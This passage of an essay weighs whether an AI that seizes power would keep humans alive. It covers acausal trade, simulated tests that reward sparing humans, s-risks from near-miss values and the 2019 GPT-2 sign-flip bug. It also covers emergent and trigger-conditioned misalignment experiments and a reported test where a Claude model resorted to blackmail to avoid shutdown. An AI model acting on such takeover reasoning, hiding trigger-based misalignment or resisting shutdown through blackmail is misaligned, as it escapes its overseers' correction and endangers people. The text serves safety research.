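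Suppose a distant civilisation has kept control of its AI and wants people elsewhere to live. It could work out what sorts of AI tend to take over and what they want. If some of them want paperclips, the civilisation could make paperclips for those that spare their creators. Although neither side would ever see the other keep its part of the deal, an AI here could predict the offer, and by sparing us it might get more paperclips overall than it could make from Earth.

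Christiano thinks the arguments for this sort of cooperation are quite strong when it takes only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Soares is much more sceptical. He uses the word "mumbojumbo" for one version, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose.

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that powerful beings elsewhere may already have norms, and that a superintelligence might have prudential as well as moral reasons to follow them. If one of those norms protected weak species, an AI might keep humans to stay on good terms with those beings. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, described an earlier draft by Bostrom as possibly part of a "Hail Mary" approach, in which people who had no reliable way to control an AI would use acausal trade to improve their chances.

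If an AI kept humans alive as part of a trade with distant traders, this motive could last as long as it expected them to keep their side of the deal. How the AI treated us would depend on what those traders wanted for us, which we can only guess.

### An AI that might be in a test

An AI might also behave well in case someone is watching. Bostrom (2003) argued that if advanced civilisations run enough simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours will live in simulations, so we should conclude that we probably do too. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he similarly argued that an AI that thought it might be in a simulation could try to behave in ways its simulators would reward. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes giving AIs a worldview based on the simulation hypothesis and testing whether this makes them less deceptive.

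Matolcsi's proposal relies on a future in which humanity builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe. Matolcsi wants that civilisation to spend a small fraction of its resources simulating societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations would have to fool an AI that is just clever enough to take over the world.

When an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators test it by watching what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people unharmed, and change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do all this before it makes itself much smarter or tries to find out whether its world is real. If it passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, it can expect at most a server to run on.

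An AI that took over the real Earth couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulated tests, so it would have a reason to pass. As it spread through space, it would become more confident that its world was real, because it would be strange for anyone to simulate so much. But by then it would have changed its code to keep protecting people, so even a few weeks of doubt might protect them for a billion years.

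This motive might lead to the best treatment of any that require no care, because the simulators would reward the AI for giving people what they want. Matolcsi would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving everyone alone, and would reduce the reward for each person killed in the takeover. An AI that kept only a small free population, or kept people only as uploads, would still get two planets. So an AI that found it hard to spare everyone might settle for the smaller reward.

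### How large the reward must be

Let *p* be the AI's estimate of the probability that it is in a test, *R* the reward for passing, and *C* what it would give up by sparing humans if its world were real. It gives up nothing real by sparing simulated ones. If it values resources linearly, it should spare humans when

*pR* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose an AI that spares humans gains ten planets if it is in a test and loses one if it is not. If it thinks the probability that it is in a test is *p*, it should spare them when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, which means when *p* is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

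However, Matolcsi accepts that an AI might lose more from delaying its expansion than from giving up Earth. A month's delay would make it lose a quarter of a galaxy, so an offer of ten planets would be far too small. The simulators would have to offer more than the AI expected to lose.

They could also run more simulations, which would make each AI more confident that it was in a test but wouldn't reduce the total reward they must give. Suppose humans keep control in one world out of ten and lose it in the other nine. If the successful world runs 90 simulations, there are 90 AIs in tests and 9 in real worlds, so each reward must be worth more than a tenth of *C*. If it runs 900 simulations, each reward need only be worth more than a hundredth of *C*. Either way, the rewards must add up to more than 9*C*.

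If humans keep control in a fraction *q* of worlds, the total reward in each successful world must be more than *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*. Assuming all the worlds are equally large, this gives the following minimum shares of a successful civilisation's resources.

| Share of worlds where humans keep control | To make up for a month's delay | To make up for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
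| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 7 billion | 1 part in 560 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 | 1 part in 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 billion | More than everything | More than everything |

Saving people in the unlucky worlds would therefore take very few resources if success is at all common, but more than anyone has if it is extremely rare.

Some AIs might accept a smaller reward. For example, one that cared only about its own survival would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. Matolcsi would give such an AI a 50% chance of surviving if it spared humans and at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. He would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity.

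### Soares's objections

Before Matolcsi's essay, Soares had argued that clever decision theory wouldn't persuade a superintelligence to be generous, and that an AI that wants paperclips would spare people only if it expected to get more paperclips that way. He thought it could tell the real world from any simulation people could run, partly because reality contains so much more computing power. Matolcsi agrees about simulations run by people today, but thinks it couldn't detect those run by a civilisation that spans galaxies and can interfere with the AI's sensors.

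Soares also saw no particular reason why simulators would reward an AI for being nice to humans rather than for, say, achieving its own goals well. Matolcsi replies that the most obvious people to simulate Earth at this moment are the descendants of people like us, and that an AI would probably think of them first. This seems reasonable, but it is a guess about what an AI would find obvious. Matolcsi also accepts that an AI might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would.

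The longest dispute was about how rare success is. Soares considered trade between branches of reality, which exist if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. He pointed out that if we estimate a 20% chance of success, it doesn't follow that 20% of the branches starting from today succeed. We might be unsure whether the problem is easy or hard, while nearly every branch goes the same way. If success were as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, about 1 in 4 × 10²², humans in the successful branches would struggle to buy a single star for those in the others. Based on the table's figures, they couldn't make up for a month's delay even if success took only 36 winning tosses in a row.

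Another commenter argued that a small random event 35 years ago could have determined whether someone like Soares was born. If his work lowers the risk of takeover by even one part in 10 billion, then success from that point can't be nearly as unlikely as 75 coin tosses all landing the right way. Soares agreed that 75 chance events would very likely be enough if they started 50 years ago. Starting from today, he guessed it would take more than 75, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He had meant the comparison mainly for people in their last moments, with self-replicating factories already approaching.

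Branches that split from ours earlier are more likely to have succeeded, but Soares thinks their survivors are also less likely to help us. People in a branch that split off recently remember us, but almost all such branches may be doomed. If the split happened generations ago, the survivors would have an enormous number of lost populations to choose from. AIs in other doomed worlds could also make competing offers, such as one that wanted staples offering to make paperclips in its own world if the AI in ours turned Earth into staples. Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of saved worlds to lost ones matters, since there would be many rescuers as well as many people to rescue.

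The survivors might also decide not to contribute. Matolcsi promises to contribute if the opportunity comes, partly because someone who is already safe may stop caring about people in unluckier worlds. Some commenters doubted that this promise could bind anyone's future self. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all their adult money on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that an adult would probably keep a vow to spend one part in 100 million of their money on them.

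Another commenter suggested that an AI that had taken over could run its own simulations, where young AIs were rewarded for ignoring humans. Matolcsi replied that most of the resources would go to the rewards, and that an AI with linear values wouldn't offer more than humans who were willing to give up several planets for one Earth.

By the end, Soares thought that the simulations added nothing to the argument and that what mattered was whether anyone would offer enough. Matolcsi agreed that an ideal reasoner wouldn't need them, but wanted to keep them because the first AI to take over might respond to a high chance of being in a test and ignore a distant trade. Soares still expected AIs to kill everyone, except that aliens might buy our brain states. Matolcsi thought the argument was a strong case against putting the chance of AIs killing everyone above 80%.

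The table supports Matolcsi insofar as there would be enough resources to provide the reward even if success were quite rare. But, as with Earth's sunlight, someone still has to want to provide it, and the AI has to believe that they will. Even then, the reward would do little to protect people during the takeover.

### Telling these motives from care

People living under such an AI would have some evidence of why it was keeping them, though most of it would be ambiguous.

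| What people might see | Motive it suggests | Why an AI that cared might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| The AI looks after skilled workers and neglects everyone else | It needs their labour | It can't yet feed everyone and needs the workers to change that |
| It keeps a few thousand people, chosen for their variety | Study, or a sample to sell | It cares too little to house more |
| It keeps only brain scans and genomes | Information, or a later sale | It plans to revive people when it can do so safely |
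| It gives everyone exactly what an agreement requires | Fear of a rival | It thinks people want to be left alone |
| It does things for people that nobody asked it to do | Care | This is care, unless it expects a reward for generosity |

An AI with no care for people would use as few resources on their welfare as it could while still getting the labour, knowledge or reward it wanted. It would cut back wherever the other party to a deal couldn't check or didn't mind. If a buyer wanted healthy humans, for example, the AI might keep them healthy but house them in very small rooms. An AI that cared about them would have some reason to give them more space even if the buyer never asked for it.

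An AI's generosity to humans is weaker evidence that it cares about them if it suspects it is in a test. Matolcsi would give an AI up to ten extra planets for improving Earth in ways its inhabitants didn't really object to, so an AI that wanted only paperclips might cure diseases and clean up the oceans to get the reward.

People would learn more from how the AI treated them after its reasons other than care disappeared. Robots might replace the last workers, a rival might collapse, or the AI might become certain that its world was real. If it still treated people just as well, either it cared about them or it had bound itself so firmly that its lack of care made no difference to them. But people would have to wait for such a change to find out, and by then they would have no way to protect themselves if the AI stopped treating them well.

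## When values closer to ours give a worse result

If an AI doesn't care about people and gains nothing by keeping them alive, it will probably kill them, leaving no humans to suffer. An AI that cares about people in slightly the wrong way has a reason to keep human-like minds, or to make more of them, and it may give them terrible lives. So bringing an AI's values closer to ours could make the outcome worse before making it better.

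Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define s-risks as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and argue that they are about as severe and as probable as extinction. For people who worry about s-risks, how bad an outcome is doesn't depend only on whether humans died out. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures without humans could differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain.

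### Almost the right minds

Brian Tomasik makes the main argument in *Astronomical suffering from slightly misaligned artificial intelligence*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering. As developers move an AI's goals away from paperclips and towards human values, they also raise the chance of getting those values almost right. An AI with almost the right values might create enormous numbers of creatures similar enough to us that we would sympathize with them.

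In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fill the galaxies with as many happy creatures as possible. The AI tries, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so the brains it builds suffer from severe depression or anxiety. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* would class this suffering as incidental, since it is an unintended consequence of pursuing a large goal.

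His other example is worse but less realistic. An AI has a perfect description of everything humans value and is told to maximise it. Then a cosmic ray flips one sign in its memory and the AI minimises it instead, which by definition produces the worst outcome within its reach. Error-correcting memory would protect against cosmic rays, and several teams could write the goal independently to catch human errors.

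But people do make this kind of mistake. In 2016, an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. The staffer who replied meant to type "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Tomasik notes that a reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

Tomasik also mentions Buddhist groups that buy caged birds to release them. Hunters trap birds to meet the demand, and some wait nearby to recapture them after their release. If nobody cared about animals, this trade wouldn't exist. He presumes that concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he thinks the balance could be different for a powerful AI.

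How much harm a reversed goal can do depends on how much of the thing in question there would have been anyway. Few futures contain many paperclips, so an AI that mistakenly minimised paperclips would hardly change anything. Suffering is different. Suppose that, by default, the future would contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that correctly minimised suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a reversed one would add nearly all the rest. If the probability of a reversal is *p*, giving the AI this goal makes things worse on average when

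*p* × (1 − 10⁻⁶) > (1 − *p*) × 10⁻⁶,

that is, when *p* is more than one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and hasn't decided whether its conclusion holds overall. It also ignores any happiness the AI might create. But it explains why someone might want an AI to have less of a value they hold very strongly.

### Keeping a goal away from its opposite

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) proposes reducing this danger by keeping AI designs far from any that would lead to a hyperexistential outcome, meaning one worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that contains a full description of human values, *V*, differs only by a minus sign from one that pursues −*V*. The AI containing *V* might also be open to blackmail, because the most effective threat against it would be to bring about the worst state by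 its own values.

Developers could try to protect against a reversed goal by adding a decoy, a term that ranks something harmless as the worst possible event, such as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. A reversed AI would then cover the universe in paper, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips. But a working AI would realise that nobody would ever make such paper unless the AI's goal singled it out, so it would delete the decoy when it designed its successor. Developers could instead choose an unimportant event that would happen occasionally anyway, but they would have to set its weight carefully, or the AI might neglect everything else to prevent it.

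Yudkowsky thinks it would be better to leave the dangerous information out of an early AI. The AI would carry out limited tasks, avoid effects its operators hadn't approved, and have no description of fates worse than death. If it learned from examples labelled by people, those people would give death and anything worse the same label.

| Outcome | Full values | Full values, reversed | One label for death and torment | One label, reversed |
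|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone lives in torment | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

An AI with our full values would aim for torment if those values were reversed. If its values instead put death and torment under a single label, the reversed AI would have no reason to prefer torment to death, and killing people would probably take less effort. The disadvantage is that this safeguard works by making the AI's values less like ours, so an AI working as intended wouldn't prefer death to torment either.

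It is also hard to apply to AIs that learn from human writing, which contains detailed descriptions of torture, war and hell. Developers can't keep such an AI from knowing what people dread most. They could only try to keep the distinction between death and torment out of its goals, which they can't yet reliably inspect.

Yudkowsky considers these outcomes less likely than ordinary extinction, because most simple goals would lead an AI to kill us without tormenting us. For the same reason, they should be easier to stay away from. Developers can't stay away from ordinary extinction in the same way, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, much as a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. They can only try to prevent the error that would turn one into the other.

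### The reversed reward of 2019

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a sign error in a real training run. The run trained OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, to continue passages from books cheerfully. Human labellers saw four continuations at a time and chose the most positive and happy one. A separate model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions became GPT-2's reward. The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

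A model trained only for reward may produce strange text that happens to score well, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from ordinary language. Let *ρ* be the probability that the original model gave to a continuation, *r* its reward, and *β* the strength of the penalty. The ideal trained model gives each continuation a probability proportional to *ρ* × e^(*r*/*β*), so a continuation has to be both plausible English and cheerful to be likely.

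While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model was trained towards low ratings while still writing natural English. Its target was now proportional to *ρ* × e^(−*r*/*β*). The table uses invented numbers, with *β* set to 1.

| Continuation | Original probability | Reward | Intended result | Result with the bug |
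|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 30% | 2 | 76% | 1% |
| Neutral | 69.9% | 0 | 24% | 19% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −8 | Almost 0% | 80% |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | −8 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

The real model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) calls the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The paper suggests that letting any labeller halt the run could have prevented this, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets factory workers stop the production line.

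The incident is good evidence that capable researchers can reverse a goal by accident and not notice for hours. It also supports Yudkowsky's worry about describing what we most want to avoid. The model produced explicit text because researchers had told labellers to rate such text very low. Without that instruction, it would presumably have written gloomy stories.

The GPT-2 bug is much weaker evidence about AIs that could take over. The output was the worst possible only by the labellers' ratings of short passages, which are far from a full account of human values. GPT-2 also had no plans and no way to resist when the researchers found the bug.

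### Whether anyone would notice

In a discussion titled *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, readers disagreed about what the incident meant for stronger systems. One reader had often reversed an objective by accident and found that the AI failed to learn. This reader estimated a less than one in a million chance that an untrained AI with a reversed objective would kill everyone before its developers noticed. The reader would have given a lower number but distrusted very small probabilities.

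Another participant lowered their estimate from roughly 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 30,000. They were still worried because the AI might learn faster than expected or the people in charge might be careless. They thought even one in a million was too high for something so bad. Others replied that a programming AI with a reversed goal would only write broken code, and that people were already looking for sign errors. One of them thought an AI based on uploaded human minds was the greater danger, since humans already torture one another.

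The lowest estimate was for an AI assumed to start out knowing nothing, but even GPT-2 had learned to write before the researchers gave it a reward. Today's AIs know far more by that stage. A reversed reward would probably still show up early as bizarre behaviour, unless the AI had a reason to hide it. When a reader suggested that it might have one, someone replied that deception takes time to learn. That reply is less reassuring if the AI already understands deception when the faulty training begins.

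A complete reversal is conspicuous, but a slightly mistaken idea of happiness could pass many tests, because the AI would say kind things about happy people and sincerely try to make more of them. The less extreme of Tomasik's two examples may therefore be harder to catch.

### The shape of the curve

Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue is zero at tax rates of 0% and 100% and higher in between. The risk would be practically zero with no alignment research, because an AI would get nowhere near human values, and zero again with perfect research. It peaks somewhere in between, so whether more research helps depends on which side of the peak we are on. Tomasik thinks people who worry about this would do more good by studying how to avoid near misses than by speeding up or slowing down alignment research as a whole.

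We can sketch a similar curve for human welfare, counting both humans and beings derived from them. Zero means that nobody is left.

| The AI's values | Likely welfare | What supports this |
|---|---|---|
| No interest in humans | Zero | Argument, which both Soares and Greenblatt accept |
| Likes something humans do | From about zero to far below | Argument, and the way people treat farm animals |
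| Wants happy minds but misunderstands happiness | Below zero | Argument alone |
| Wants existing people alive and comfortable | Above zero | Argument, and the way people treat pets |
| All our values, reversed | As low as possible | Argument, and one bug in a small model |
| All our values | As high as an AI can make it | True by definition, if humans agree on their values |

If we plot how well humans fare against how close an AI's values are to ours, the curve has a wide dip in the middle and a narrow, very deep one next to the perfect match. The narrow dip represents an AI with our values reversed. It is next to the perfect match only if we measure closeness by how small a change to the AI's design would give it our values, because a reversed AI's behavior is as far from ours as possible.

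Average welfare can dip even if most of these AIs aren't cruel. Suppose an AI that cares about humans in a slightly wrong way gives them lives worth 10 if things go well and −100 if they go badly. The average is below zero if the chance of a bad result is more than 1 in 11. If the bad result is worth −10,000, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 is enough. Nobody can estimate such chances with confidence, so the depth of the dip is a guess, and there may be no dip. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that goals leading to a worthless future can exist even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees, but not that such goals are likely.

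Tomasik is unsure whether AIs that nearly share our values would cause more suffering overall. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might run simulations full of agonised minds if they were useful, without regard for their suffering, so the left end of the curve could also be below zero. An AI with nearly the right values might at least avoid the worst agony, or it might misunderstand consciousness so badly that it created few minds capable of suffering.

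*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a low estimate of the danger from an AI's active wishes about humans, partly because Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the particular people now alive. Greenblatt thinks goals formed from training proxies could make the universe somewhat worse than an empty one, though probably much less bad than one optimised for suffering. Threats are the exception, because an AI might mistreat people to pressure another being that cares about them, and this could be worse for those people than death.

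A commenter on the notes was more pessimistic about an AI whose goals included something about humans, and guessed that 99% of such takeovers, an admittedly made-up number, would end in crude simulated humans saying "amazing work!!!" around the clock. If the simulations were too crude to feel anything, welfare would be zero, as with an indifferent AI, and this part of the dip would disappear.

A close match to our values may also be less good than it looks. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI aligned with society's present values could preserve and amplify society's moral blind spots. People might then flourish while other beings suffered on a vast scale.

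### Is it better to be kept than to die?

Few people would choose endless torment over death. It is harder to compare death with a comfortable life under an AI that gives people no say in the future.

One LessWrong commenter on Yudkowsky's posts about sunlight wrote that "it's better to be a happy pet than to be dead" and couldn't see why human values would rule out living as the pets of AIs. The commenter argued that evolution had no opportunity to make people dislike such a life, and that following a powerful leader often served our ancestors better than rebelling. The commenter added that most people begin life in the care of parents who are much more powerful than they are, and that many people today depend on others and their lives still have value.

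If the pet really is happy, it's hard to dispute that this is better than death. That doesn't mean people should accept the arrangement while they can still avoid it, and the commenter agreed that stopping AI development might be better if it allowed time to build AIs that cared more. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because good parents prepare their children to live without them.

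Other commenters disagreed about what being a pet would involve. One meant only that humans would no longer influence civilisation, though individuals might have great freedom in their personal lives. Another answered that pets have no say over their own lives either. Most of us already have almost no influence on civilisation and don't feel like pets, so for many people the loss of personal freedom would matter more. But humanity as a whole could no longer correct its keeper's mistakes.

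Contentment is also poor evidence that captives are doing well if their keeper can influence what they want. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone formed it to fit what is available, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. An AI could create such preferences slowly, by raising children who never hear of any other life, or quickly, by altering brains.

Some changes of this kind are reasonable. People who become disabled often find life better than they had expected, and telling them they are deluded would be insulting. They reached that view through experience and could have reached a different one, whereas a person whose brain an AI has altered to enjoy captivity could not. If that person would have refused the alteration beforehand, their later gratitude doesn't make up for it.

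People born after a takeover may have no earlier self whose wishes the AI overrode. Suppose an AI leaves everyone now alive free for the rest of their lives, but designs later generations to be docile and easily pleased. These descendants would not otherwise have existed, so if their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the AI made any of them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem. Yet many people think a breeder does something wrong by producing a flat-faced dog that struggles to breathe, even though that dog could never have been a healthy wolf.

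So two AIs could end up with equally docile humans but commit very different wrongs. An AI that altered living people would injure them, perhaps badly enough to count as killing them. An AI that designed their successors might injure nobody, as long as it didn't stop people from having the children they wanted, but humanity would still lose much of what it might have become. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should find the second AI far less frightening, while someone who cares mainly about the long-run future might see little difference.

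### A failed utopia

Yudkowsky's short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* is a useful test of these distinctions. Stephen Grass wakes in a windowless cell with a woman more beautiful than any he has met, including his wife, Helen. A withered figure tells him it is an AI. Its maker wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never wanting to lie or tamper with anyone's mind.

The AI has made Stephen young again, stopped him from ageing, prevented lethal violence and made it possible for people to thrive on cake. But it has concluded that men and women can't make each other as happy as possible unless it alters their minds, which it doesn't want to do. So it has sent all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere far away, and created an ideal partner for each person. Helen and their daughter are safe, but Stephen won't see them for decades. The AI knows exactly how people would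 have wanted it to behave, but it doesn't care because their objections aren't on its list.

The AI has many of the right values, and the result is much better than death: everyone survives, and most people will apparently be happier within about a week. Its values are closer to ours than a paperclip maximiser's, and in this case that helped, so the story doesn't belong in the dip. But the AI still wronged Stephen. It broke up his marriage and separated him from his daughter, knowing he would refuse, and becoming happy with someone else later wouldn't amount to consent. The AI left his mind alone but changed everything around him, so the precaution against tampering with his mind protects him less than the AI's maker must have hoped.

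The woman is five minutes old, conscious and designed to suit him, and she feels guilty about what has happened to Helen. If her life goes well, it is hard to say that the AI harmed her by creating her. One might still object that it made a person for someone else's benefit.

Readers disagreed about whether this utopia had failed. Some thought it sounded like a good deal, while others found it repellent. Yudkowsky wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and whether as many women would defend a version told from Helen's side. *Eutopia is Scary* argues that even a successful future would shock people who arrived in it suddenly, so Stephen's horror doesn't prove that the utopia failed. The AI predicted everyone's objections and overrode them, which is a better reason to think it did.

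As a precaution, the AI must die once 90% of humanity has asked it to, and it disappears before the end of the story. Its changes remain, but the men can rebuild their technology and eventually travel to the women. Without that precaution, the same AI could have gone on rearranging people's lives forever to make them happy.

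## What experiments show about small changes in training

Researchers have made small changes to the training of existing language models and checked how the models' attitude to people changed, at least in what the models say and how they act in simple tests. Nobody can directly test how slightly different AIs would treat people after taking over the world.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

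In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described an effect they called emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published the work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o by training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example was a request for help with Python code and an answer that contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it.

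According to Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When a question called for philosophical reflection, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humanity. The effect also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba. Nature Asia says it is still unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to another.

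Betley and colleagues also trained models on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and in the original tests these models didn't show the effect. A few words in each request explaining why the user wanted the code apparently determined whether a model talked of enslaving people. The code itself may have mattered less than what it implied about the assistant, since slipping a security hole into a stranger's program suggests a different character from writing one for a lesson. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a similar pattern with false facts. Training a model to state a falsehood misaligned it less when the training data described a world in which the falsehood was true.

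Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). A model that had learned to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Answers with subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Misalignment also appeared when training rewarded a model for wrong answers instead of giving it wrong answers to copy.

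The OpenAI team then compared activity inside the network before and after fine-tuning. They found a feature, meaning a pattern of activity, that is strongest when the model reads toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning this feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the fine-tuned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, so the model takes on their other traits as well.

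If this is right, a little training can change a model's attitude to humans a lot because the new attitude is already in the model. Very little training may be enough to turn a helpful assistant into a villain, or the reverse, even though we would describe the two very differently.

### How easily good behaviour returns

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of wrong answers in a training set of 6,000 examples. Some misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were wrong in health, or 75% in code. They then trained the insecure-code model on correct code, and about 120 examples almost eliminated its misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well.

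Small corrections like these might let developers repair a near miss, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that they can also hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained models on a mix of bad and harmless examples, then tested them with and without a cue that resembled the bad examples. For models trained partly on insecure code, the cue was an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template. For models trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, it was a mention of fishing or the sea.

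| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary helpful chat | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

Misalignment also returned with the code cue after the researchers followed training on insecure code with training on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version of the code, the control in the original experiment, gave misaligned answers when the test questions contained cues from that training. The control had seemed not to cause misalignment in the original experiment.

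These models behave a little like the AI in Kokotajlo's goals supplement whose if-else compromise leads it to consider people only in certain situations. Their average behaviour is nearly perfect, but how they treat a particular person depends on whether something in the situation triggers the other character. Nobody could list in advance all the triggers that might come up in a takeover.

The size of the effect varies a lot between experiments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) covers 12 open models and finds a consistent effect in only two. Larger models tended to show it more strongly. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early mostly avoided the problem and kept more than 90% of task performance. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), by contrast, models fine-tuned on medical, financial or sports data gave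 misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but traces this largely to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could swing back and forth repeatedly. This is a reason not to rely on the figure of 120, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI's quick recovery had the same cause.

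### Changing what a model reads about AI

Fine-tuning comes late in a model's training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed an earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. They trained four models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

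The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one scenario, based on a passage about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, an AI has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. For about two thirds of the scenarios, the researchers had also written documents about AIs in similar situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for two of the models.

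| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had much more effect than the bad ones, and they helped even in scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. They also helped more than removing discussion of AI, perhaps because a model can't learn what it looks like for an AI to resist temptation if its training data contains no examples. The timing mattered little. When the good documents were added only in the last 1% of the initial training, the finished model made misaligned choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% when they were included throughout.

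Later training narrowed the differences but didn't remove them. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the finished model that had read about aligned AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one that had read ordinary text. The model that had read extra documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better aligned than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to represent it. So a change that moves a model away from human values at one stage can leave it closer to them at the end than it would otherwise have been.

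The experiment only had the models choose between two options, and training cost too much for the team to repeat each run and measure how much the results varied by chance. Training on text about good AIs did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

Companies have seen similar effects in larger models. One of Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail in a test to avoid going offline. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company mainly blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Anthropic reduced this kind of behaviour to zero in its tests by training a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas, even though in the tests the model faced the dilemma itself and could act. In another experiment, Anthropic trained two open models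 first on documents about the principles they should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither kind of training alone reduced it nearly as much.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that this kind of training can be fragile. They had models assign ships to trade routes in a fictional world. One model first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In later tests where the motives conflicted, each model mostly followed the motive it had read about.

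| Documents the model read | Chose as those documents describe, after ambiguous examples | The same, after 2% of the examples favoured the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers who follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Dispatchers who maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

The two columns of results differ by only 164 training examples, which outweighed documents containing 190 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. In conversation, though, the charter model that had switched to profit still endorsed the charter about as often as the one that hadn't. If a principle like "don't kill all the humans" disappeared from an AI's motives in this way, people who talked to the AI might not notice.

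The models had no earlier opinions about this fictional charter, but concern for human life appears throughout their training text, so 164 examples might not displace it so easily. Baines and colleagues also worked from public descriptions of the method, and AI companies may apply it better.

### What models say a life is worth

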